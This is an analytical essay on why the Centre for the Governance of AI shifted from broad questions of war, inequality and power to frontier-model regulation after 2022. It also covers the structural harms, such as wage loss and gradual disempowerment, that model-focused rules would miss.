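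Four days later, Heim and Anderljung (2022) worked out one idea in *Future of Compute Review*, which advised the British government on how to provide computing power for AI research. They argued that training compute was a useful proxy for a model's performance, which was in turn a proxy for its potential impact, good or bad. They expected compute to become a particularly important factor in deciding how heavily governments regulate future systems. This reasoning underlies the compute threshold that Anderljung and his co-authors discussed a year later.

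Heim and Anderljung proposed "tiered access" for a possible public fund that would provide researchers with compute. A project that wanted more compute would have to pass a stricter review of its safety practices. They also recommended that the fund be able to host models behind an online interface. For example, the operator of a drug-discovery model could block it from returning any molecule whose predicted toxicity was above a set level.

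The submission was much more modest than the 2023 proposals. The reviews would have applied only to people who wanted government compute, so a private lab with its own chips could have ignored them. The submission did not mention licences. Heim and Anderljung also cited the 2019 article on structural risk, but only to support the point that AI could cause accidental harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* later used the article in much the same way.

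GovAI announced its policy team in August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The start of the shift is therefore best dated to 2022, and August is the clearest marker because GovAI then had both a team and a list of priorities. That date marks the choice of direction better than the scale of the change, because the team had three members and nothing in its plans shows that work on models and developers would soon make up most of GovAI's output.

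### What continued after 2022

The Centre for the Governance of AI continued to publish work that would have fit the 2018 agenda. Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao wrote about China's large language models. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* addressed a question close to Dafoe's concern about value erosion. Other papers covered international institutions for advanced AI and measures to build confidence between states.

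Robert Trager's group also continued its research on races. Trager, Mckay Jensen and Nicholas Emery-Xu wrote about how the price of compute relates to the "safety tax", the extra cost to a developer of making a system safe. Their paper is counted under compute in the table, although its subject comes from the agenda's questions about what safety costs and who will pay. The fall in work on politics and conflict may therefore be a little smaller than the table shows.

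GovAI's economics research depended heavily on Anton Korinek, who wrote all five economics papers in the 2023 list, alone or with a co-author, including the one on market concentration. He also gave the US Senate a written statement on preparing workers for an uncertain future with AI. In 2024 the number of economics papers fell to one. Sam Manning, whom GovAI had hired to study the automation of labour, co-wrote that paper and all three economics papers in 2025.

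Some researchers proposed using model evaluations to address older concerns. In 2023, Eoghan Stafford, who had modelled technology races with Trager and Dafoe, advised the White House's science office to evaluate advanced models for "potential autocratic misuse". Evaluators could then check models for part of the risk of robust totalitarianism described in the 2018 agenda.

The new programme also included work on diplomacy. In July 2023, Garfinkel and Heim wrote about what the first global AI Safety Summit should try to achieve, and thought it might be a brief opportunity to bring China into global AI governance.

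### From 2024 to 2026

In its account of 2024, GovAI named three core research areas: compute governance, risk management by frontier developers, and frontier AI regulation. It described the economics of AI, international governance, technical governance, and the governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) as "emerging" areas. The label is odd for the first two, which had been part of GovAI's work since its early years, and suggests how far its focus had shifted.

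GovAI also replaced its policy team with more flexible workstreams and made Anderljung director of both policy and research. It planned two new teams for 2025. Schuett would lead a risk management team to help developers write and improve their safety frameworks, and Luca Righetti would lead a threat assessment team to test claims about AI risk against evidence. Both teams fit the 2023 programme, since a developer needs to know how likely a harm is before deciding which test results should stop a release.

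GovAI expanded its research staff from 11 to 17 in 2025 and said its work covered a wider range of topics than in previous years. The economic research was more empirical than much of Korinek's. One project estimated that language models could directly affect 17% of the tasks done by an average American company's workforce, or 47% if the company partly built them into its other software. Another project, a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work, found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most of the tasks tested.

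Work on geopolitics returned too, but most of it concerned American competitiveness. Manning wrote about export controls and export promotion. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, found the totals were similar, and concluded that lower construction and operating costs probably did not explain American companies' interest in the Emirates. This work addressed the relative strength of countries, but not how a crisis between them might turn into a war.

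The 2025 list contains no paper that clearly belongs under politics and conflict, partly because of the sorting rule. The data centre study counts as compute, a report on sharing AI's benefits between countries counts as economics, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* counts as "other", although its subject is close to the interacting systems Dafoe had in mind in 2018. If all three counted as politics and conflict, that category would still make up only 11% of the list.

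Competition between developers reappeared in the research on risk management. Sophie Williams and colleagues examined company policies that allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them, and identified several concerns. This situation is a small version of the race that Dafoe described, and GovAI planned more work on it for 2026.

GovAI's plans for 2026 were broader, covering how states use AI (including for military purposes), the automation of AI research, and society's ability to withstand harm from AI. It also wanted to expand its economic impacts team. But most of the detail in the plans was about existing work, such as audits of frontier developers and threat models for cybercrime, chemical weapons and attacks on the electrical grid. By November 2026, John Halstead, who had led the threat modelling team, had become director of research, and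 Anderljung had become a principal researcher.

The five analysis posts GovAI had published in 2026 by early November were closer to the existing programme than to the new plans. Four were about models or developers: how companies make models follow their published specifications, Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks, the danger that coding agents could help people build harmful biological tools, and the conditions under which outsiders evaluate models. The fifth reported a survey of 185 officials, which found that most government workers used AI every day for routine tasks. None was about military AI, although posts are only a small part of GovAI's output and research on a new subject can take more than a year to appear.

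## What drove the change?

The best-supported explanation for the change is that governments wanted proposals they could use. The next best is that the arrival of language models gave regulators something specific to regulate. Leaving Oxford also made it easier for GovAI to expand its policy work. GovAI probably changed focus partly because rules for companies are easier to write than agreements between rival states, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. It had close ties to AI companies and depended heavily on one funder, but there is little evidence that the companies or the funder chose its direction.

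Some of these causes fit GovAI's choice of direction in 2022 better, and others fit the surge of publications in 2023.

### Governments wanted proposals

If official demand drove the shift, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) should have produced more advice once governments began asking for it, and on the subjects they asked about. The timing fits fairly well. GovAI said in its report on 2023 that governments and companies felt pressure to act but that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". It listed seven pieces of policy advice from the 15 months to March 2024.

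That account comes from a report partly aimed at donors. In an earlier account, given when GovAI announced its departure from Oxford in 2021, its representative said policy work had already grown for three reasons: the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some people at GovAI wanted to do more policy-relevant research. This is the most direct explanation anyone at GovAI gave at the time.

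Demand explains the choice of subject less well. In 2023 the White House science office asked the public about national priorities for AI, a broad question that left plenty of room for other topics. In *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues called for specific regulation of frontier models and also wrote about compute and democracy. GovAI researchers also told officials about autocratic misuse and the future of work, so they must have had their own reasons for concentrating on models.

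Work like *Frontier AI Regulation* may also have helped prompt some of the later demand for rules on frontier models. The paper's first version came out in July 2023, before Biden's executive order and the British summit. Demand probably explains much of the volume of GovAI's 2023 output and its practical form, but not why it focused mainly on models.

### Language models gave regulators a target

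In GovAI (2026), Garfinkel recalled that the most impressive AI systems at the time of GovAI's founding were "more or less toys", such as DeepMind's programs for playing Go and Atari games. Requiring a licence to release a Go program would not have protected anyone. By August 2022, AI systems had changed enough for Anderljung to ask whether regulators should target foundation models.

A year later, the UK government's *Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks Discussion Paper* (2023) defined frontier AI in similar terms, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The definition mainly covered language models such as those behind ChatGPT and excluded powerful narrow systems such as AlphaGo.

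ChatGPT came out too late to explain the choice GovAI made in August 2022. Earlier language models could have influenced it, and GovAI's 2021 report lists, among its affiliates' work, a February 2021 paper on the capabilities and social effects of such models. But in its 2021 and 2022 announcements, GovAI did not give language models as a reason for doing more policy work. Their role is an inference from the timing and from the subject of the new research.

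A comparison with Google DeepMind strengthens the inference. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Dafoe said that his team at DeepMind tests models for dangerous capabilities, forecasts when such capabilities will arrive, and advises on policy. The team's work also led to Google's framework for managing extreme risks from frontier models.

Dafoe and Garfinkel ran different organisations, one inside a company and one outside, and both turned to much the same problems. A change in the technology would explain this better than events inside GovAI alone. The comparison is imperfect because Dafoe was also GovAI's president and the two groups shared ideas and co-authors.

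Language models also made job losses and competition between the United States and China more pressing, so their arrival does not fully explain GovAI's focus on developers. Dafoe argued in 2020 that expecting superintelligence soon favours a focus on its likely developers, so a change in forecasts could be another reason. But Anderljung did not mention one when he announced the policy team.

### The departure from Oxford

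GovAI left Oxford for administrative reasons, not to write regulations. Dafoe had been informally advising two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and the company offered him a senior post. Oxford would not let him hold a dual appointment, which GovAI needed to remain an Oxford research centre. GovAI's staff decided to set up an independent nonprofit, an option they had already considered because it would reduce administrative costs and most of GovAI's members worked elsewhere.

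Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he could advise DeepMind better from inside, where he would understand its decisions and reach more of the people making them. He also thought highly of Hassabis and Legg's judgement and concern for safety. He did not describe the move as a rejection of GovAI's research, and in the same interview he still argued that technology opens doors and that military and economic competition forces people through them, which is close to the theory behind structural risk.

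The best evidence that leaving Oxford affected GovAI's research comes from Garfinkel. In January 2022, he said GovAI planned to explore more policy work because leaving had given it flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and developing programmes. GovAI had also raised $3.8 million for the coming years. Garfinkel's explanation deserves a lot of weight because he ran GovAI and wrote this seven months before it announced the policy team.

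Still, more flexibility would have helped almost any programme grow. When GovAI relaunched in October 2021, its listed team included two people working on strategic modelling and a lead researcher on economics, as well as a head of policy. GovAI had also advised the European Commission on regulation while still part of Oxford, so the university had evidently not prevented such work.

The change of director does not explain much either. Garfinkel's research on the causes of war gave little reason to expect a turn towards company safety standards. Dafoe stayed on as president, so he and Garfinkel both had some influence over what followed.

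### Rules for companies are easier to write

No authority can reliably fine a great power for breaking a rule the way a national regulator can fine a company. Dafoe had already judged in 2018 that AI met few of the conditions that make international agreements likely. Researchers who wanted results within a few years therefore had good reason to work on regulating companies.

In the podcast episode *Markus Anderljung on the AI Policy Landscape*, Anderljung recommended that people who want to influence AI labs look for problems the companies already have or will soon have. His advice was about labs, but it suggests that he chose problems partly by whether anyone was ready to act on them.

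Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people trying to shape history should put their effort where it will last, and not where the surrounding structure will push back with equal force. He was talking about the history of technology, so applying this to GovAI is an inference. But it shows how someone could believe strongly in structural risk and still choose to work on company rules. If rivalry between states defeats most attempts to restrain it, rules for a handful of companies may look like a better place to start.

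The same argument also gives a reason for doubt, because competition can weaken company rules too. A careful developer may lose customers to a careless one, or a country with strict rules may lose its AI industry to another.

This explanation also does not fully account for the timing. Agreements between rivals were already difficult in 2018, but Dafoe still made them a central topic of the agenda. The difficulty can help explain the turn in 2022 only in combination with something that had changed by then, such as the arrival of foundation models or governments' growing interest in regulation. Robert Trager's group also kept working on international proposals, so GovAI did not simply drop the harder problem.

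### Links with AI companies

People have moved between GovAI and AI companies in both directions:

| Person | Role at GovAI | Role at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founder and first director | Joined DeepMind in 2021 |
| Jade Leung | Researcher who worked closely with Dafoe | Later led a team at OpenAI |
| Anne le Roux | Head of partnerships | Joined Anthropic in early 2023 |
| Emma Bluemke | Research manager | Left for Anthropic by May 2024 |
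| Jonas Schuett | Risk management researcher | Had been an intern at Google DeepMind |
| Sam Manning | Economics researcher | Had done research at OpenAI |

Former fellows have also taken jobs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but several of these moves came too late to affect the choice GovAI made in 2022. Le Roux and Bluemke worked mainly on operations and research management, and they were leaving GovAI, so their moves are weak evidence that Anthropic influenced GovAI's research.

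*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, nine of whom appear in GovAI's October 2021 list of staff and affiliates. The nine include Anderljung, Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, who set the paper's direction and had worked together on *AI Policy Levers*, also published in October 2021. By 2023 Leung and O'Keefe were at OpenAI, but they were long-standing colleagues from GovAI's network. Their involvement is at least as consistent with GovAI's ideas spreading into OpenAI as with the reverse.

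When GovAI announced its departure from Oxford, a reader asked how it could work freely on regulation that might affect the share price of DeepMind's parent company if a DeepMind employee helped to lead GovAI. GovAI's representative replied that in its policy work it had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. Despite the reader's concern, GovAI researchers publicly argued two years later that governments should regulate models like Google's.

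A company could also benefit from regulation that its smaller rivals cannot afford. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) used 17 expert interviews to examine how industry influence can turn policy against the public interest. The content of the 2023 proposals does not show whether this happened at GovAI, because people might have supported licences out of fear of either a catastrophe or competition.

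GovAI has rules to limit such influence. Its *Conflict of Interest* page, written while Dafoe chaired the advisory board, said that staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict would have to withdraw from the decision, and that those with a strong conflict would also have to avoid sharing their opinions on it. GovAI did not accept donations from for-profit organisations.

These rules are sensible, but they apply to particular decisions. They would do little to stop researchers who talk often with AI companies, or hope to work for one, from gradually coming to see the companies' problems as the most important ones. The rules also did not bind co-authors employed elsewhere.

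The links to companies have since changed. Dafoe is no longer on the board, and GovAI (2025) does not describe any of the five directors as an employee of a frontier AI company. GovAI has given several such companies feedback on their safety frameworks, so its contact with them has probably increased. But most of this work came after the change in direction and cannot have caused it.

### What the funders asked for

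Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was GovAI's largest funder and could plausibly have influenced its work. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, it had given GovAI nearly $3 million, compared with more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of that combined total, although the Forum's list leaves out some donors. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy also sat on GovAI's board until 2024.

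Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI do not mention regulation, and their purpose did not change around 2022, which is some evidence that it did not push GovAI towards regulation. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000, which GovAI planned to spend on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. In December 2021 it recommended $2,537,600 over two years for building the field, including research and training for people who wanted to enter it.

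The next grant, in May 2023, was for general support, and Open Philanthropy again described GovAI's work as doing research and developing talent. According to Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, the grant's listed amount rose from $1.5 million in March 2024 to $3 million by July. The descriptions of later grants are similar. Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support 2024* (2024) records $2.5 million, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records another $2.8 million.

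The stated purpose of these grants barely changed, so it is a poor explanation for the Centre's change of subject. All of them were for work on potential risks from advanced AI, a category broad enough to cover both the 2018 agenda and the 2023 proposals. General support also lets the recipient decide what to study. Pressure from the funder is still possible, since grant descriptions are only a paragraph or two long and would not record informal advice.

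Money probably affected the size of the new programme more than the decision to start it. GovAI's spending rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025. In its report on 2023, GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years, but it had already published its best-known proposals by then.

### Two models of what research is for

In his 2020 essay, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe had explained how research on one subject might prepare people to act on another. He argued that research creates assets that people later draw on when they make important decisions. These assets include published answers, expertise, reputation and contacts.

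On what Dafoe called the *product model*, research is valuable mainly because it answers a specific question. Most of the value of vaccine research, for example, comes from a vaccine that works. On the *field-building model*, research is valuable mainly because it helps the people involved and their field. It brings in experts from other disciplines, gives thoughtful people more authority, and trains junior researchers and helps them find jobs.

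Dafoe estimated that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the research product. This was a personal judgement, and his essay included no calculation to support it. The view was also convenient for him as head of a young institute that could not yet point to many policies based on its papers. He added that most researchers should probably still focus on producing good research, since the other benefits come largely from doing it well.

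Dafoe's main example was the international control of AI. He thought a detailed plan written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, but that people would learn a lot from attempting it. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, technical details, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe wanted experts who could adapt to such details and had the trust of decision-makers. His move to DeepMind a year later followed the same reasoning.

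### Did GovAI abandon its programme or use what it had built?

Under the product model, the shift means that GovAI largely stopped answering questions about war, power and competition. Under the field-building model, it means that in 2023 GovAI drew on the people and relationships it had spent years developing for a time when governments would need help.

The record for 2022 and 2023 fits the second reading better. Many of the people who wrote the proposals came from GovAI's existing network. Anderljung had spent part of 2022 on secondment to the British Cabinet Office. Leung later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and, by November 2025, the prime minister's adviser on AI. Garfinkel's remark that GovAI had been preparing for years could be hindsight, but Dafoe described this strategy three years before governments sought advice.

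However, GovAI relied much more on its people and contacts than on its earlier findings. Much of the expertise behind the proposals was new. Lennart Heim joined GovAI through its winter fellowship with limited experience and became a leading figure in compute governance within about two years. The earlier research on deterrence and bargaining contributed little to the 2023 safety standards. Dafoe's example of a crisis worth preparing for was an international race in military AI, while most officials who approached GovAI in 2023 wanted help with domestic policy.

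If Dafoe's 80% estimate is roughly right, publication counts also miss most of what GovAI was producing and may make the change look more abrupt than it was. But the field-building model explains the change a little too easily, since an institute could switch to almost any subject and say that its earlier work had built the necessary capacity.

GovAI kept some of the expertise it would need to return to the older questions. Trager still leads its international work, and Jeffrey Ding, who studies technology and the rise and fall of great powers, has joined the board. GovAI's plans for 2026 also included military AI. But its research on conflict between states had almost stopped by then, and such expertise is hard to maintain if few new researchers are learning it. GovAI had let this part of its original programme run down considerably by 2025, though it did not abandon the programme in 2023.

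## What did the proposals leave out, and does it matter?

The 2023 proposals would do little about most of the dangers that Dafoe set out in 2018. They are directly relevant to misaligned AI, and binding rules could stop companies in the same country from neglecting safety to compete with each other. But a government could enforce every proposal and still face mass unemployment, a security service with too much power or a war with a rival. How much this matters depends on whether officials treat frontier regulation as one part of AI policy, as Anderljung and colleagues advised, or as most of it.

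### Six old concerns and three new tools

The table sets six concerns from the agenda against the main tools of 2023. The entries are judgements about what each tool could do, because governments have hardly tried using these tools for such purposes.

| Concern in 2018 | Evaluating models | Monitoring developers and models | Licensing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarianism | Could reveal skills useful for surveillance or propaganda | Could expose misuse by customers, but hardly by the state that does the monitoring | Could block some models, but adds to state power over AI |
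| Great-power war | Could reveal cyber or weapons skills | Could support a treaty if rivals trusted the results | Little effect on armed forces |
| Value erosion | Little effect | Little effect | Protects safety from competition, but few other values |
| Inequality and job loss | Could show which tasks a model can do | Could show how widely firms use it | No effect without economic conditions |
| Market concentration | No effect | Could show which firms lead | May make it worse |
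| Ideal global institutions | Could supply common standards | Could supply ways to check compliance | Leaves open who should hold the power |

The proposed tools help least with the economic concerns. Dafoe expected AI to increase inequality, partly because digital products cost almost nothing to copy, which favours a single winner, and partly because a growing share of income would go to the owners of capital rather than to workers. He also asked whether countries would compete to offer AI companies low taxes, and whether they could negotiate a global tax system to prevent this. Testing a model does not address these problems. A government could attach economic conditions to a licence, such as a duty to share profits, but the safety standards proposed in 2023 included none.

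Global institutions are a partial exception. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out who should be entitled to make which decisions about AI, under what voting rules, and with what protection against dictators and oppressive majorities. Common tests would give an international body something to enforce, but they would not settle who should run it. He also thought it best to build the right principles into today's arrangements, while the stakes are fairly low. By that reasoning, a modest national regulator could be a useful start.

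The agenda also contains an argument for setting some of these subjects aside. Dafoe wrote that his questions about domestic politics, including those on inequality and forms of government, were generally less relevant if artificial general intelligence arrived within ten years. Someone who expected that in 2023 could reasonably have worked on dangerous models first. The argument is weaker for problems whose remedies take many years to put in place, as a global tax agreement probably would.

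### How authoritarian rule became autocratic misuse

In 2018 Dafoe named six things that seemed especially important to whether a government is liberal and democratic: how equally people share wealth, and the technologies available for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. His concern was the balance of power between citizens and the state, since AI could strengthen either. For example, software might strengthen citizens by letting Americans promise to vote for a third party only if 40% of other voters promised the same.

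Two responses to the White House's 2023 consultation on AI priorities came closer to turning this concern into a rule about models. The Centre for the Governance of AI listed Eoghan Stafford's response under the title *Evaluate Advanced AI Models for Potential Autocratic Misuse*. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) described the threat to democracy mainly as disinformation, which malicious people could use to sway elections or damage trust in leaders. Its account of the threat did not include surveillance and repression by governments. It also called for AI companies' profits to reach more people and for a wider range of interests to have a say in decisions.

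Recasting the problem this way is useful because an official can order a test but not a balance of power. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can read a million private messages and pick out the people most likely to organise a protest. The developer could then make repression harder by training the model to refuse such requests or by declining to sell it to certain security services.

However, the same model probably does the same thing for a company that wants to find the angriest of a million customers, so the test result would not distinguish the dictator's use from the company's. Many of the relevant systems are also not frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* gives the example of predictive policing, in which software is supposed to identify where crime is likely or who is likely to commit it. Police have used such software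 for years, and the 2023 definition of frontier AI excludes such narrow systems.

The word "misuse" also implies that somebody is doing something wrong. A parliament could lawfully automate its police a little at a time, for good reasons such as cost, until few officers remained who could refuse an order. Dafoe worried about losing that check, which would happen whatever the parliament intended. A government that meant to use AI against its own citizens also couldn't be relied on to judge whether a model was too useful for doing so. Tests for autocratic misuse would work best in countries that already restrain their governments, and against customers abroad.

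### War between rivals

Civilian regulators have little authority over the armed forces, so licensing is a poor remedy for an arms race. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how competition pushes people out of military decisions. A state that turns down a better AI system may look irresponsible, and as AI takes on more military control, operations become too complex for people to oversee. The paper proposes arms control in which each country insists that its adversaries keep humans in charge of their weapons. This makes sense even if the adversaries distrust one another's officers, as long as they fear fully autonomous weapons more.

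Evaluations might help to verify such an agreement. In the agenda, Dafoe asked whether inspectors could examine a machine's objectives separately from its capabilities, which might let them check compliance while learning fewer technical secrets. But rival armies would need tests that each side trusted even when the other had strong reasons to cheat, and it is hard to rule out dangers with existing tests even when the company that made the product cooperates.

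Government testing could even add to the rivalry. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*, the National Security Agency will help develop the classified tests of cyber skills under President Trump's June 2026 order. The order is meant to protect national security, but a government could use the same results both to identify dangerous models and to choose the best one for attacking someone else. Foreign governments could not easily know which use it intended.

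### A harm that every model passes

The following example uses invented figures, and no model in it goes wrong. A company develops a general-purpose assistant for office work. It cannot help anyone make a weapon, it resists attempts to trick it, and it does what its users lawfully ask. Employers adopt it and several similar products for accounts, contracts and customer service. Over ten years national income doubles, while the share that goes to wages falls from 60% to 20%. The starting share is realistic, since Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) report in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century.

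| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 400 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 1,600 |
| Tax on wages (30%) | 180 | 120 |
| Tax on capital (20%) | 80 | 320 |
| Share of this tax revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 27% |

The country is much richer, but its workers earn a third less in total. The government's revenue has risen from 260 to 440, and most of it now comes from the owners of capital, so officials have less financial reason to care whether ordinary people are educated, healthy and employed.

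Now suppose that the country has adopted all the 2023 proposals, including licences:

| Regulatory step | What the regulator would learn |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities and controllability | The assistant poses no severe risk |
| Review by outside experts | The same, perhaps with a note that it is very good at office work |
| Decision about release | The assistant needs no extra restrictions |
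| Reports on large training runs | Several companies are building similar models |
| Monitoring after release | Lawful use is high and rising |
| Licence application | The assistant meets the standards |

Monitoring comes closest to detecting the harm, because the developer would know how many firms had handed their accounts to the assistant. But under the 2023 standards, the developer would respond to important new information by repeating the risk assessment, which would again find no severe danger to public safety. A regulator could add a question about employment, which would fit Anderljung and colleagues' wish to track effects on institutions, but it would have to invent a method for answering it.

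Even a regulator that saw the problem could not solve it by acting on this model alone. If it withdrew the assistant, employers would switch to another, and wages would fall almost as quickly. Withdrawing all the assistants would stop the loss of wages but also eliminate the extra income. The harm meets the 2019 test for a structural risk because changing one company's behaviour would barely reduce it.

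*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces a similar path, in which AI with general capabilities displaces workers, which leads to a loss of human autonomy. People may welcome AI with general capabilities, so much of the risk management has to come later, in how society integrates AI and whether people can meet their basic needs.

Officials in the statistics office or the tax authority would probably notice the harm first. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to collect more of this kind of evidence, none of which describes an individual model. They suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand it.

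### The case for calling the rules structural

The best defence of the 2023 proposals is that common rules change the incentives of every company they cover. Zwetsloot and Dafoe named regulation and legal liability as the usual way to relieve structural pressure within a country. Anderljung and colleagues started from a similar idea, that innovation can impose "excessive negative externalities on society". Dafoe had applied the concept of externalities to all four of his catastrophes.

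In the earlier example of a level race, an expected legal penalty of 15 points would outweigh the 14.6 points that each developer gained by rushing. Both would then do better by being cautious, and the risk of disaster would disappear. A careful company would have good reason to want the law, because it could stop worrying that a careless competitor would undercut it. A voluntary promise would not have the same effect, since each company could still gain by breaking it.

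This defence is strong where the competition is domestic and concerns safety. However, it depends on a capable regulator, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that regulatory bodies' lack of money and skill was usually the biggest obstacle. It also depends on penalties large enough to matter to a company that expects to make huge profits by being first.

The defence is much weaker between states. If the two developers are in different countries and only one country imposes the penalty, its developer becomes cautious while the other keeps rushing. The risk of disaster falls to 10%, but the cautious developer can now expect only 41.4 points, compared with 84.6 for its rival. The government that imposed the penalty has given the other country an advantage and will probably face demands to repeal the law.

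A large country can reduce this problem by applying its rules to foreign companies that want to sell there, but it cannot apply them to a foreign army. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted the American defence official Bob Work, who expected the United States to delegate such decisions to weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the extra speed. An American licence for commercial models would not change what those adversaries did.

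The defence also fails for the office assistant. A common rule removes competition only over what it covers. If every developer has to test for help with biological weapons, none can gain by skipping the test, but they can all still compete to sell the product that replaces the most staff. Governments could also write common rules on how AI is used, through employment law, taxes or limits on police use. Those would be structural remedies too, but they would mostly bind employers and public bodies rather than developers. The 2023 proposals therefore apply a structural remedy to only a narrow set of harms.

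### Early complaints about neglect

Some people in the same circles thought the balance was wrong at the time. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer called Justin argued that misuse and misalignment were receiving most of the attention while structural risks might end up mattering most. Justin suggested that researchers who worry that AI will escape control might be making the same mistake as William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who worried that Britain would run out of coal. Jevons had noticed a real trend, but he considered only the first obvious obstacle, and not what would happen if people kept burning fossil fuels.

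Justin proposed borrowing from climate science, where researchers project the causes of harm and then look for weak points and possible remedies. For AI, this would mean tracking a few capabilities likely to be both transformative and troublesome.

The coal example gives some reason to doubt that people have thought of all the important risks. But it fits poorly with Justin's other claim, that work on structural risks has to begin early. If Jevons could hardly have foreseen the scale of what was coming, as Justin conceded, an early start would not have helped him much. The proposal to measure things is more persuasive than the analogy, because measurements can be useful even to people who have guessed wrong about the future.

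### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, published two years later, made the fullest case that rules for frontier models miss something important. Kulveit and colleagues, including David Krueger, argued that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Krueger had complained in 2023 about the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse.

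They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this need restrains even a dictator. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the need weakens, and votes and strikes may lose force too. This extends Dafoe's point about a dictator's soldiers to nearly everyone.

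Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live comfortably and still hold elections, but they have less and less influence over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The office example above shows only relative disempowerment.

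They also explain why people might fail to correct course. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which helps them grow further. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. For example, if the state taxes AI to support citizens who no longer earn wages, they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A country that limits AI to protect its people's influence may fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in places where people have the least power.

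Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They cite the 2023 paper on model evaluation by Shevlane and colleagues as an example of work on other scenarios. Their suggestions include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems' ownership of property, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic processes. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because people will try harder to get round such limits the more they cost.

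The evidence for the political part of the argument comes largely from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose any reason to look after displaced workers. It exaggerates when it says that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway also has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a windfall if they are already in place. Another problem with the proposed tax is that a state that relies on AI taxes is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

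### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear, but objects that some humans will by default keep their capital, which will earn a large income that superhuman AI can invest for them. In the office example, income from capital does quadruple, so a country where everyone owned shares could do very well. But the objection itself assumes that only a small fraction of people would own much, which raises Dafoe's question about inequality again. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that wealth preserves power during rapid growth. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

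Another reply is that political action can address the problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for AI agents, the "A-corp", and considers the objection that it would let AI systems accumulate wealth at humanity's expense. It answers that governments can redistribute income to people who lose their jobs, and that humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

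The office example gives this reply some support. Workers' take-home pay falls by 140, from 420 to 280, while tax revenue rises by 180, so the government could make up the whole loss and have 40 left over. The two sides really differ on whether it would keep paying people for decades when it no longer needed their work. Voters would be in a strong position in the early years, when they could still strike and officials still needed them, which is a reason to settle the terms early.

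In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this one leave out resistance. They include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, so in them society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people have repeatedly shaped new technologies through their own interests and organised action, and because the anticipation of powerful AI could itself set off major conflict.

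The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues did ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and gave reasons. But they gave far less attention to how people might succeed. Jedlička offers little comfort either, since a violent reaction against AI could itself do great harm. If the criticism is right, the harm in the office example would probably show up in strikes and elections well before any AI regulator noticed it.

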